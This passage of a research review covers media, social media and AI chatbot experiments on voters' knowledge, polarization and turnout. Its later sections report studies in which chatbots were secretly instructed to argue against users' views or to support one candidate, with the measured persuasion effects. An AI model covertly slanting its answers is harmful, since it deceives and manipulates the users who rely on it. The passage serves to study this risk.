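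But television audiences may behave differently. According to PolitiFact, Broockman and David Rothschild found that partisan news diets are more one-sided on television than online and that people stick to them for longer. PsyPost reports newer research showing that partisan television reaches more people than scholars had thought and leaves them more isolated from other views. Many of these viewers are weak partisans or independents, and some regularly watch a channel that leans against their own politics.

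Slanted news is most likely to sway centrists. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model for 2008, an extra three minutes of Fox a week made a centrist one percentage point more likely to vote Republican, but a typical Republican less than half a point more likely. An experiment on devoted Fox viewers may therefore be weak evidence of how the channel affects the rest of its audience.

Even a small audience can decide a close election. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate that Fox moved about 10,800 votes to Bush in Florida in 2000, if its effect there was the same as elsewhere. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Halving the estimate to allow for the errors in the availability data would still leave about ten times the winning margin.

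## What social media experiments found

Cable viewers get a channel's politics when they pick the channel, but social media users pick whom to follow and software usually decides which posts they see first. A story about the Senate may appear between a friend's wedding photos and a dog video. Because users can see such stories for free and without looking for them, social media could bring back the accidental learning that Prior thought cable had reduced. It could also crowd out the news with entertainment, or fill people's feeds with angry posts from their own side.

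Researchers can test these possibilities with randomized trials because a platform can close an account or change a feed for one person at a time, while a television transmitter sends the same broadcast to everyone in range.

### Leaving Facebook before an election

In the 2018 study mentioned earlier, Allcott and colleagues asked about 2,800 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the midterm elections, then randomly chose some of the users to deactivate. Those who left Facebook also spent less time on other social media, watched more television alone, and saw more of their friends and families. They knew less about the news and were less polarized.

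Two years later, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger study with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and published it as *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The comparison therefore covers the last five weeks. Compliance was good, with only 15% to 20% of the $150 group using the platform on a typical day.

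Meta paid for the study and employed some of the researchers, but the academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta had no right to block the results.

Staying off Facebook reduced people's knowledge of the news, measured by their ability to tell real recent events from invented ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations, a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. For example, people who had left were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were also less likely to believe some false stories, such as the claim that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots, but this effect was smaller and not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. An overall index of knowledge, which also covered the candidates' policies, hardly changed when people left either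 platform.

People who gave up Facebook made little effort to replace the news they had lost. Facebook users who let the researchers track their phones normally spent about 43 minutes a day on the app. Those who gave it up spent roughly eight more minutes a day on other social apps, two more on Instagram and one more on news apps. They also reported getting political information slightly less often from television and online news outlets, perhaps because they had come across those outlets' stories on Facebook. The same news was still easy to find, so difficulty finding it can't explain why they knew less. This fits the view that many people lack a motive to look for news, and suggests that they learn from news they happen to see.

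Polarization didn't fall along with knowledge in 2020. In the 2018 study, leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 standard deviations and affective polarization by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues could rule out an effect on issue polarization of more than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. They suggest that people hear about politics from so many sources during a presidential campaign that leaving one platform makes less difference. The two studies also asked about different issues.

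Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations among people who left each platform in 2020, which was not statistically significant. An effect of that size would still matter. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.02 standard deviations a year since 1978, so it would offset about a year and a half of growth. The true effect of leaving Facebook could be zero or twice the estimate. The study is good evidence that a few weeks on Facebook do not greatly change how people feel about the other party, but weaker evidence that ten years on it would make no difference.

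The effect on policy views also differed by party. Leaving Facebook made strong Democrats more polarized on the issues and may have made strong Republicans less so. Both changes would make sense if Facebook had been pulling everyone's views slightly to the right. People who left also reported fewer votes for Donald Trump, a drop equivalent to about 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden. This result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. It may be partly due to chance, because people's opinions of Trump changed too little to explain a shift of that size.

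Leaving either platform had no detectable effect on turnout, whether the researchers used self-reports or official voting records. They could rule out changes of more than about 1.6 percentage points. People became less politically active in other ways, mainly by posting less about politics and signing fewer petitions online.

Asimovic and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 556 Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the main political divisions are ethnic. They asked some users to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Those who deactivated knew less about the news, as in the United States. But they also thought less well of other ethnic groups, according to *New Study in Bosnia and Herzegovina Finds Deactivation of Facebook Accounts Linked* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The effect was more common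 among people in ethnically homogeneous areas. A plausible reason is that Facebook was one of the few places where these people came across members of other groups, and without it they spent more time with neighbours from their own.

| Experiment | Users | Length | News knowledge | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook, 2018 | About 2,800 | Four weeks | Fell | Fell on policy issues, no clear change in affective polarization |
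| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | Five weeks | Fell | No clear change of either kind |
| Asimovic and colleagues, Facebook, 2019 | 556 | One week | Fell | Regard for other ethnic groups fell |

Knowledge of the news fell in all three experiments, and a later field experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, also found that the platform leaves people better informed. The effect on polarization was much less consistent. Polarization fell along with knowledge in the United States in 2018, but not in 2020, and in Bosnia hostility rose as knowledge fell. So there doesn't seem to be a general trade-off between political knowledge and lower polarization. Polarization may depend more on what people do instead of using Facebook and who they do it with.

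### Changing what the feed shows

Deactivating an account removes news along with everything else a user sees there, while an experiment on the feed can keep people on the platform and change only what they see. Meta and its academic partners ran three such experiments during the 2020 campaign, each lasting three months. The resulting papers appeared in July 2023 and are among those covered by Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

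In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly.

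*Reshares on social media amplify political news* tested a feed without reshared posts, the ones users pass on from somebody else. People with this feed saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but they did not become less polarized. Like the results of the deactivation studies, this suggests that people learn about the news on Facebook largely because their friends pass it on.

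*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* is the most direct test of the argument that reading their own side polarizes people. Nyhan and colleagues cut the amount of content users saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. The 23,377 people in the experiment did not become measurably more moderate or warmer towards the other party. This counts against a strong version of the argument, but the cut was limited. Someone who had seen 30 such posts a day for years would still see 20.

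Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have found larger effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump. People who switched the other way did not move back to the left.

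The researchers have a good explanation for this. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. These users kept seeing the activists' posts when the algorithm was off because they still followed the activists.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed the feed more precisely in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, 1,256 X users browsed with software that identified posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and moved them down the feed for some users and up for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder.

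These results conflict less than they seem to. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed policy views but not affective polarization, so their polarization result agrees with the Meta studies. If a feed pushes Democrats and Republicans equally far to the right, the distance between them stays the same, so a study that measures only polarization will miss the shift.

The kind of post matters too. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts, while the Meta experiments changed the order of posts, how posts reached people or whose posts they saw. Most posts from like-minded people don't attack the other party, so removing a third of them may remove few attacks. The chronological feed showed users fewer uncivil posts, which might have reduced hostility, but more political ones, which might have increased it, so the effects could have cancelled out.

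The Meta experiments also took something away from people who had used the platforms for years. The X results suggest that switching an algorithm on can have effects that switching it off doesn't reverse. Similarly, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which starting to use social media changed people's politics more than stopping did.

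The platform and the year could explain the rest of the difference, since Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different users, owners and algorithms. Researchers could test this by moving hostile posts up and down Facebook feeds. If people's feelings changed by about two points there too, the type of post would matter more than the platform.

### Reminding people to vote

The largest experiment on turnout took place on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US midterm elections. Bond and colleagues describe it in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). Almost all of the 61 million users saw a message encouraging them to vote. It included a link to information about polling places, a button for telling friends they had voted, and pictures of friends who had already pressed the button. A randomly chosen group of about 600,000 saw the message without the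 pictures, and another group of about the same size saw no message.

Official records showed that people who saw a message with their friends' faces were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The message without the faces had no measurable effect, although it gave the same help finding a polling place. In the calculus of voting, such help reduces C, the cost of voting. The faces didn't change C, but they may have increased D, the satisfaction people get from voting, by reminding them that friends would notice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that social pressure raises turnout than that cheaper information does.

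Most studies cannot detect an effect as small as 0.4 points. Even the 2020 deactivation study, with tens of thousands of participants, could rule out only changes in turnout about four times that size or larger. Social media may therefore still bring a few extra people to the polls, which could matter in a close race.

### Following content creators

Young Americans now get much of their news from professional video creators. To study the effects, Chmel and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five new creators that an algorithm had matched to each person's tastes.

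Some participants got progressive creators who mostly covered politics. Others got creators who mostly covered topics like food, fashion or celebrities but occasionally discussed a policy from a progressive point of view. A third group got creators who almost never mentioned politics. The researchers also sent some people short text summaries of policy issues every two weeks and left others alone.

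Recommendations alone had only a modest effect. The researchers gave some participants only the creators' names and links, paid others a dollar for each creator they followed, and offered the rest $20 for passing each of nine nonpolitical quizzes on the videos. People offered quiz payments became about 40 percentage points more likely to answer several questions about their creators' videos correctly, compared with a gain of only about five points for the other two groups. All three groups were recommended free videos that matched their interests, so most of the difference came from the motive to watch. Participants offered quiz payments watched a total of roughly 55 to 75 videos by their assigned creators. Many watched mainly to pass, since viewing was more than nine times as high in weeks when a quiz was open.

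Among people with the quiz payments, even those who followed the non-political creators learned something about politics. The table shows how many of three questions about recent political news people answered correctly. The text summaries did not contain the answers.

| Group | Share of the creators' videos that were political | Correct answers before the election | Correct answers in January |
|---|---|---|---|
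| Left alone | – | 43% | 57% |
| Political creators | 77% | 19 points higher | 14 points higher |
| Mostly non-political creators | 20% | 10 points higher | 7 points higher |
| Non-political creators | 10% | 5 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Text summaries | – | 4 points higher | 2 points higher (could be chance) |

The quiz payments led people to spend about 10% more time on social media overall and to watch less television. These changes probably explain why followers of the non-political creators learned anything. Their learning is some evidence against the simplest fear, that entertainment leaves no room for the news. But news is a small part of what people watch. Among participants who received no intervention and shared their YouTube histories, the typical person watched 930 videos during the experiment, and on average only about 7% of a person's videos were political.

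The creators also influenced people's opinions. Just before the election, followers of both kinds of progressive creators were 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations to the left of people who followed the non-political creators. Part of this gap was apparently due to the non-political group drifting to the right. Chmel and colleagues think that this young and fairly liberal group was seeing content more conservative than its own views, or that conservative videos were more persuasive that year. The views of people who followed the progressive creators had barely changed compared with those of people who weren't given any creators to follow.

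Their behaviour in January is better evidence of a lasting effect. The researchers let everyone divide $100 among a list of charities and paid out some of the donations. In the control group, 61% gave to at least one liberal cause. The share was about 13 percentage points higher among followers of the mostly non-political creators and 8 points higher among followers of the political ones, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. The mostly non-political creators therefore had about as much influence with roughly a quarter as many political videos. Their followers rated them as more trustworthy, which may explain this.

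Progressive creators increase polarization if they make liberals more liberal, but may reduce it if they win over conservatives. The study found signs that the effects were larger among people who initially disagreed with the creators. It tested no conservative creators. The managers of the programme that sponsored many of the progressive creators helped design the study but had no access to the data.

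Following the creators did not make people more likely to register, vote or attend a protest. This counts against the view that better-informed people vote more, because the group with political creators had gained 19 points on the quiz just before the election. But turnout in 2024 was the second highest since the 1960s, so there were fewer non-voters than usual to persuade, and only 1,771 participants let the researchers check their voting records. The quiz also covered facts, such as which state Tim Walz governed, that someone can learn without feeling any surer about how to vote.

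### From one person to a whole society

All these experiments changed what some people saw while everyone else went on as before. Allcott and colleagues point out that closing Facebook for everyone could also change what news outlets cover and how people get information. The effect on society could therefore be much larger than the effect on one person, or go in the opposite direction.

Suppose that Facebook has widened the average gap in warmth between the parties by ten points. Two of those points come from what people read on Facebook. The other eight come from politicians who have learned that insults spread well online and now repeat them on television. If researchers pay 1,000 people to leave Facebook, the gap among them will narrow by two points, because they still hear the insults on television. If Facebook closed, the politicians might change their behaviour and the gap could narrow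 by all ten.

The experiments could also exaggerate the harm of losing a platform. Someone who quits Facebook while their friends stay misses the news those friends post. If everyone quit, friends might share articles elsewhere, and local newspapers might win back some advertisers and hire more reporters. People could then end up better informed, even though the participants who quit individually knew less.

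Experiments on individuals can be misleading. If researchers in 1960 had paid a few hundred families to switch off their televisions, the families might have read the newspaper more, but the newspaper would already have cut its local stories because of television. The experiment would not have measured that part of television's effect.

Effects can also spread between friends. In the 2010 voting experiment, close friends of people who saw the message became slightly more likely to vote as well. Many people in the comparison group must have had close friends who saw the message, so comparing the two groups understates its total effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole communities to one group or the other, for instance by paying most students at some colleges to leave a platform and none at others.

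A few weeks is also short compared with the years most participants had already spent on these platforms. They had chosen their friends, followed their favourite accounts and formed many of their opinions before the experiment began, and closing an account for five weeks does not undo that.

Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to join the 2020 study, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample. These participants were more liberal than other users and more engaged with civic content. The researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups to correct for this, but people who will give up Facebook for $150 may differ from those who won't in unmeasured ways.

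Results from one election may not apply to the next. Leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization before the 2018 midterms but not before the 2020 presidential election, and the apparent rightward drift in the creator experiment may have been specific to 2024. Companies also change their algorithms often, so an experiment from 2020 tested a feed that people may no longer see.

Most of the American experiments took place around national elections, which people generally knew about already. Social media might raise turnout more in a school board or council election, where a friend's post could be the only reminder that there is a vote.

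## What experiments on AI chatbots and voters found

The nearest precedent for AI advisers is the voting advice application, a website that matches voters with parties in a few minutes. These websites were in use long before AI chatbots, and they save people the trouble of reading party manifestos. If that trouble keeps people from voting, the websites should raise turnout.

### Voting advice applications

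A voting advice application asks users whether they agree with a series of policy statements, then ranks the parties by how closely their positions match the user's answers. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz report in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* that Dutch voters used one called Stemwijzer 6.8 million times before the 2017 election, in a country with 12.9 million eligible voters.

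Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz combined the results of 22 studies from nine countries. On average, the odds of voting (the number of people who vote divided by the number who don't) were 1.87 times as high among users as among non-users. If 70% of non-users vote, this ratio implies that about 81% of users do. In experiments, door-to-door canvassing has raised turnout by about 0.8 percentage points in Europe and 2.5 in the United States. A few minutes on a website are unlikely to raise turnout several times as much as a canvasser's visit.

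Most of the studies compared people who had chosen to use an application with people who hadn't, and people who already plan to vote have more reason to look for advice. The five estimates from randomized experiments gave an average odds ratio of only 1.24, which would raise turnout from 70% to about 74%. The plausible range was 68% to 80%, so the applications may have had no effect. The experiments also found a smaller effect on vote choice. Users' odds of changing their vote were 1.04 times those of non-users, compared with 1.44 times across all the studies.

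The experiments could have missed real effects, though. In a Swiss experiment, 83% of the people researchers encouraged to use an application did so, but 69% of the others also used it, so the two groups differed much less than the researchers had intended. Many experiments also measured only whether people switched parties. Advice can make one person switch and convince another to stay, and the two effects then cancel out.

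In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues avoided both problems during the 2024 UK general election. They surveyed more than 3,000 voters and required a randomly chosen half to use an application before they could finish the survey and get paid. Nearly all of them did. The other half answered the same policy questions without seeing any advice, so the researchers knew which party the application would have recommended to each of them.

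Right after using the application, people rated the top-ranked party 1.2 points closer to their own views, on a scale from 0 to 10, than the other group did. Nearly two weeks later, after the election, the difference was still 0.4 points. Among people who had been undecided, the advice raised the share who reported voting for the top-ranked party by 6.7 percentage points. When Germann and colleagues counted only party switches, as earlier researchers had done, they found no effect.

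But the application had no statistically significant effect on turnout. People with little interest in politics said right afterwards that they were more likely to vote, but this effect soon disappeared. A second experiment, with about 29,000 people who had found the same application on their own, also showed a change in party preferences but not in how likely people said they were to vote. The change in preferences was about half as large as in the survey, perhaps because unpaid users were less attentive.

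This is good evidence that voters will use simple advice when they choose between parties. It also makes poor experiments a less likely explanation for the lack of an effect on turnout, since the same people learned something and some of them acted on it.

Voting advice applications also tell users which party is closer to them, which is what voters want to know in Vaeth's model. The experiments did not test the model's prediction that users' own policy views become more extreme.

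### A chatbot against the official voter guide

California sends voters an official guide to the measures on the ballot. The 2024 edition was 144 pages long. *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could make the same information easier to use.

Researchers recruited 1,463 California voters in October 2024 and assigned each person one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half got the relevant pages of the voter guide on screen, and the other half got BallotBot, a chatbot that answered questions using only the guide. Everyone then took a five-question quiz with their source open and earned 20 cents for each correct answer.

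Two of the questions were basic, with answers on the first page or two of the guide. The other three were in-depth, such as what share of Californians live in places that already have rent control. The chatbot made no difference on the basic questions, which people with the guide answered correctly 82% of the time. On the in-depth questions, it raised the share of correct answers from 76% to 89%.

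BallotBot saved people only about ten seconds over the whole quiz, because they spent about seven seconds less on each in-depth question but over five seconds more on each basic one.

People with the chatbot were also about half as likely to be confident in a wrong answer to an in-depth question. Ash and colleagues interpret this as the chatbot reducing overconfidence, though it may partly be because these people gave fewer wrong answers.

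Ash and colleagues then tried to measure the cost of information directly by asking participants how much money they would want for answering one more question with the same source. People who find it tedious to look things up should ask for more. A computer drew a random amount between nothing and a dollar. Anyone who had asked for more than this amount skipped the question, and everyone else answered it for payment.

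In the standard version of this method, people receive the amount the computer draws, so they do best to name their true price. Here, according to the paper, they received the amount they had asked for, which gave them a reason to ask for more. Someone willing to answer for as little as 10 cents would do best on average by asking for 55 cents, and someone willing to answer for nothing would do best by asking for 50. If participants reasoned this way, their bids overstate the cost of information, and any reduction in that cost would lower their bids by only half as much.

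The average bid was about 45 cents, and the chatbot did not change it significantly. Among people who had seen their quiz scores, the chatbot lowered bids by 6 cents for those who had known little about the measure and by 12 cents for those without a college education, although the latter group had only 123 people. Among people who had not seen their scores, it made no clear difference. Ash and colleagues suggest that people did not realize how useful the chatbot was until they saw how well they had done. This is fairly weak evidence that the chatbot made information feel cheaper, even though it clearly gave people better answers.

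The chatbot did encourage people to explore. At the start of the survey, participants wrote down questions that mattered to their own decision, and later they could look for the answers without being paid. People with the chatbot spent 45 seconds on this, compared with 25 seconds for people with the guide, though they were no more likely to find an answer. The extra time could reflect greater curiosity or a slower search. About 12% of people with the chatbot also clicked through to information on another measure, compared with 7% of people with the guide, which is a clearer sign of interest.

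Everyone could keep using their source for free after the survey, but only about one in seven people came back to it during the next week, with no significant difference between the chatbot and the guide. Most participants had shown that they could use the tool, so difficulty can't be the main reason they didn't return.

At the end of that week, 1,169 of the participants took another quiz without access to either source. Both groups answered 66% of the questions correctly. One reason the chatbot group did no better may be that about a third of the messages to the chatbot were quiz questions people had pasted in, which does little to help them remember the answers.

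People who returned to the chatbot during the week scored nine percentage points higher than other chatbot users, and people who returned to the guide wrote better explanations of how they planned to vote. Both groups chose to return, so they may have been more interested from the start.

After the election, about 900 participants reported whether they had voted. In the guide group, 93% said they had voted for president and 85% on their assigned measure. The chatbot had no clear effect on either figure. The result for the measure is more relevant to the swing voter's curse, which implies that people skip measures they don't understand. But the guide group had also read about the measure, so both groups may have been more likely to vote on it than people who had read nothing. The sample was also too small to rule out an effect of four or five percentage points in either direction.

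BallotBot ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, and far stronger models exist now. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes and handle vaguer questions. It might also hold people's attention better, but greater accuracy alone would not make people remember the answers or use the chatbot again.

### Chatbots against other sources

Most voters would compare an AI adviser with a web search rather than with an official guide. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) made this comparison at the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They asked 1,147 UK residents to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19), using either a search engine or one of three chatbots. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements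 about all four topics before and after doing the research.

Participants who did research with a chatbot became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by almost exactly the same amount as those who used a search engine. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, roughly two minutes less than search engine users. Participants' opinions moved slightly in a progressive direction, equally with both tools, so a shift in opinion after using a chatbot doesn't by itself show that the chatbot is biased.

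Presenting AI-written material as a chat may add little to its effect. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, gave 5,432 registered US voters AI-written material before the 2024 election, either as a short article or as a chat. Material that refuted rumours about voter fraud and errors on the electoral rolls made people less likely to believe them, both immediately and after the election. The articles worked about as well as the chatbots, but only a tenth of participants got articles, so the study could have missed a small difference.

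*In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) compared a voting advice application that included a chatbot with one that had extra information built in. The 159 users rated the two about equally, but they asked for information more often when it was built in. Some people may not want to make even the small effort of typing a question.

A chatbot has a clearer advantage when it focuses on the issues a particular voter cares about. Semra Sevi and colleagues built one that drew on party platforms, speeches and voter guides, and tested it on nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who did not identify with a party. According to Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, the chatbot improved participants' knowledge of where the parties stood by about 13 percentage points on the issues each participant cared about most and by about 4 points on other issues.

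Sevi's chatbot had little effect on which party users preferred or how they intended to vote. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports the same pattern. The British application did change preferences, possibly because it told people which party was closest to them, whereas Sevi's chatbot explained the parties' positions and left more of the comparison to the user. Sevi's explanation is that American politics is so polarized that young people may not want to align with either party.

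The most encouraging result for turnout comes from a chatbot based on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections. During the 2024 campaign, the chatbot's developers tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas against their preferred source of election information. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people who used the chatbot became more likely to say they would vote and chose candidates closer to their own policy views.

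| Chatbot | Participants | Knowledge and choices | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallotBot (Ash and colleagues) | 1,463 Californians | Better on in-depth questions, no difference a week later | No clear effect on reported turnout |
| Three general chatbots (Luettgau and colleagues) | 1,147 UK residents | Same gain as from web search | Not measured |
| Party-position chatbot (Macdonald) | Nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 | 13 points higher on issues they cared about | Little effect on voting intentions |
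| Ballotpedia-based guide (Stanford Impact Labs) | 2,474 Californians and Texans | Choices closer to their own policy views | Higher intention to vote |

### Stated intentions and recorded votes

None of the results in the table comes from official voting records. An intention to vote is weaker evidence than a reported vote, because people can easily state an intention and not follow through. Intentions can also fade quickly, as they did in the British experiment. Someone who has just used a voter guide is thinking about the election, but may not be two weeks later.

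Reported votes are a better measure, but people can misremember or claim to have voted when they didn't. In the BallotBot trial, so many people said they had voted for president that the chatbot could have raised the figure only slightly.

Researchers could solve both problems by matching participants to official records, as they did for the Facebook message that raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points. But if 85% of people would vote anyway, a trial would need about 125,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. With trials of one or two thousand people, researchers can rule out a large effect of chatbots on turnout, but not a small one.

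### Whether chatbots reduce hostility

Early evidence gives little reason to fear that chatbots will make partisans more hostile. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), the published study of the Ballotpedia-based guide, found that users felt more positive about the other party's supporters. This was a side effect, since the guide was designed to inform people about the ballot.

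Other researchers have tried to use AI to reduce hostility between partisans. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested conversations with AI on 1,983 Democrats and Republicans. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that contact with an AI made partisans less hostile to each other.

Mistaken beliefs about opponents may help explain such results. In one part of the *Synthetic Contact* study, Republicans averaged 3.7 on a five-point scale of concern for the environment, but Democrats guessed they would score 2.2. Republicans guessed Democrats' scores much more accurately. A Democrat who learns that most Republicans care about the environment has one less reason to dislike them.

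But people do not normally ask a chatbot to correct their view of the other party. They may be more likely to want one that agrees with them, which is the concern in the argument about biased readers. In a separate trial with 1,711 participants, Luettgau and colleagues told some chatbots to support whatever the user already believed. These users' beliefs changed no differently from those of people who used an ordinary chatbot. This is reassuring about a single research session, but it is weak evidence about the effects of years of agreement.

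### Chatbots that argue for one side

Chatbots can be much more influential when their developers tell them to persuade. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, a summary by the American think tank AEI. This was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in elections in Canada and Poland.

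People can move along a scale without changing their vote. Futurism reports that the pro-Harris chatbot changed the choice of about one in 21 participants, and the pro-Trump chatbot changed the choice of about one in 35. Participants reported these choices to researchers, so the results have the same weakness as stated intentions to vote.

In *Science* the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that long conversations full of information were the most persuasive, but they doubted whether people would have such demanding conversations about politics outside a survey. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) quote this doubt and set out to test it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

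A 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI can persuade people to take political actions*, is relevant to turnout because voting is a political action. Neutral advisers have not raised turnout, but they have mostly tried to make people better informed. A chatbot designed to get its users to vote might raise it.

Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it in 2026. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to spend eight weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind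 about the policy.

The covert version moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was not statistically significant. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On an index of three questions, the covert version had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations.

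The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade users about basic income. Users were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, yet after five weeks only a third of them had encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and some suggested questions to the platform, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

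But the argument's rarity in covert conversations explains only part of why they had less effect than open ones. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, it moved them by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.51), a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The argument was also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

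Timing probably matters too. Researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many people had heard the covert argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had given the covert chatbot a chance to make its argument within the last day, the effect was about three times the overall average. This comparison is less reliable because it depends on what people chose to talk about, but it suggests that some of the 21 points would also have faded.

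### What this implies for an adviser with a slant

Users of an AI adviser bring up politics themselves, so the 1-point result is a poor guide to what a slanted adviser could do. The 21-point result isn't a good guide either, because an adviser meant to seem neutral could not argue so openly.

A smaller test from the same study more closely resembles asking a slanted adviser about a ballot measure, where the voter wants to discuss the subject and does not know that the answer favours one side. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced view and others a more favourable one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation about basic income. More than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

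A slant would probably have a smaller effect in a presidential race. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect opinions to move less on more polarized issues. A slant should matter most in votes on obscure ballot measures, in local races and among undecided voters. Undecided voters were the group whose choices changed after they used the British voting advice application.

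In the trial with 1,711 people, however, Luettgau and colleagues also told some chatbots to argue for a randomly chosen side, and these changed beliefs no more than ordinary chatbots did. Half the time, the user already agreed with the chosen side, which left less room for persuasion. The users also had a research task to complete, and people who are checking particular facts may be harder to sway than people who want an opinion.

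The total effect also depends on how many people the chatbot reaches. If 1,000 people use a chatbot whose covert arguments move support by 1 point, ten of them change sides. Open persuasion that moves support by 21 points would change as many minds if it reached 48 of the 1,000. A company could therefore have more influence by slanting answers weakly for everyone than by slanting them strongly for the few who ask about politics.

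Users may notice a covert slant, however. People who used the covert version were slightly more likely than others to call the chatbot biased and were less willing to keep using it, even though it had rarely raised the subject. Outsiders could also detect a slant by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

Warning people that a chatbot is biased can weaken its influence, whether that influence is good or bad. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had been warned in a short message that it was biased against their party. Because ChatGPT was correcting a mistake, the warning made people more likely to keep believing something false. Politicians who call every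 chatbot biased could therefore protect voters from slanted chatbots but also stop them from learning from accurate ones.

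## Forecasting the civic effects of AI advisers

Most of the chatbot experiments gave people an adviser and paid them to take part. A forecast for a whole country also depends on how many voters will ask an adviser unprompted, how good the answers are, and what those voters would otherwise have read. It should also allow for effects on newspapers, because advisers draw on reporting that others pay for.

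### Who asks

Few Americans seem to have used chatbots to prepare for the 2026 midterm elections. In mid-October, 8% of adults told the Pew Research Center that they were using one to find election information (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). About half of adults use chatbots, so most users had not asked about the elections.

People who used AI chatbots for election information mostly wanted facts. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the survey, says that 76% of these users looked up candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere. Only 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, or about 3% of all adults.

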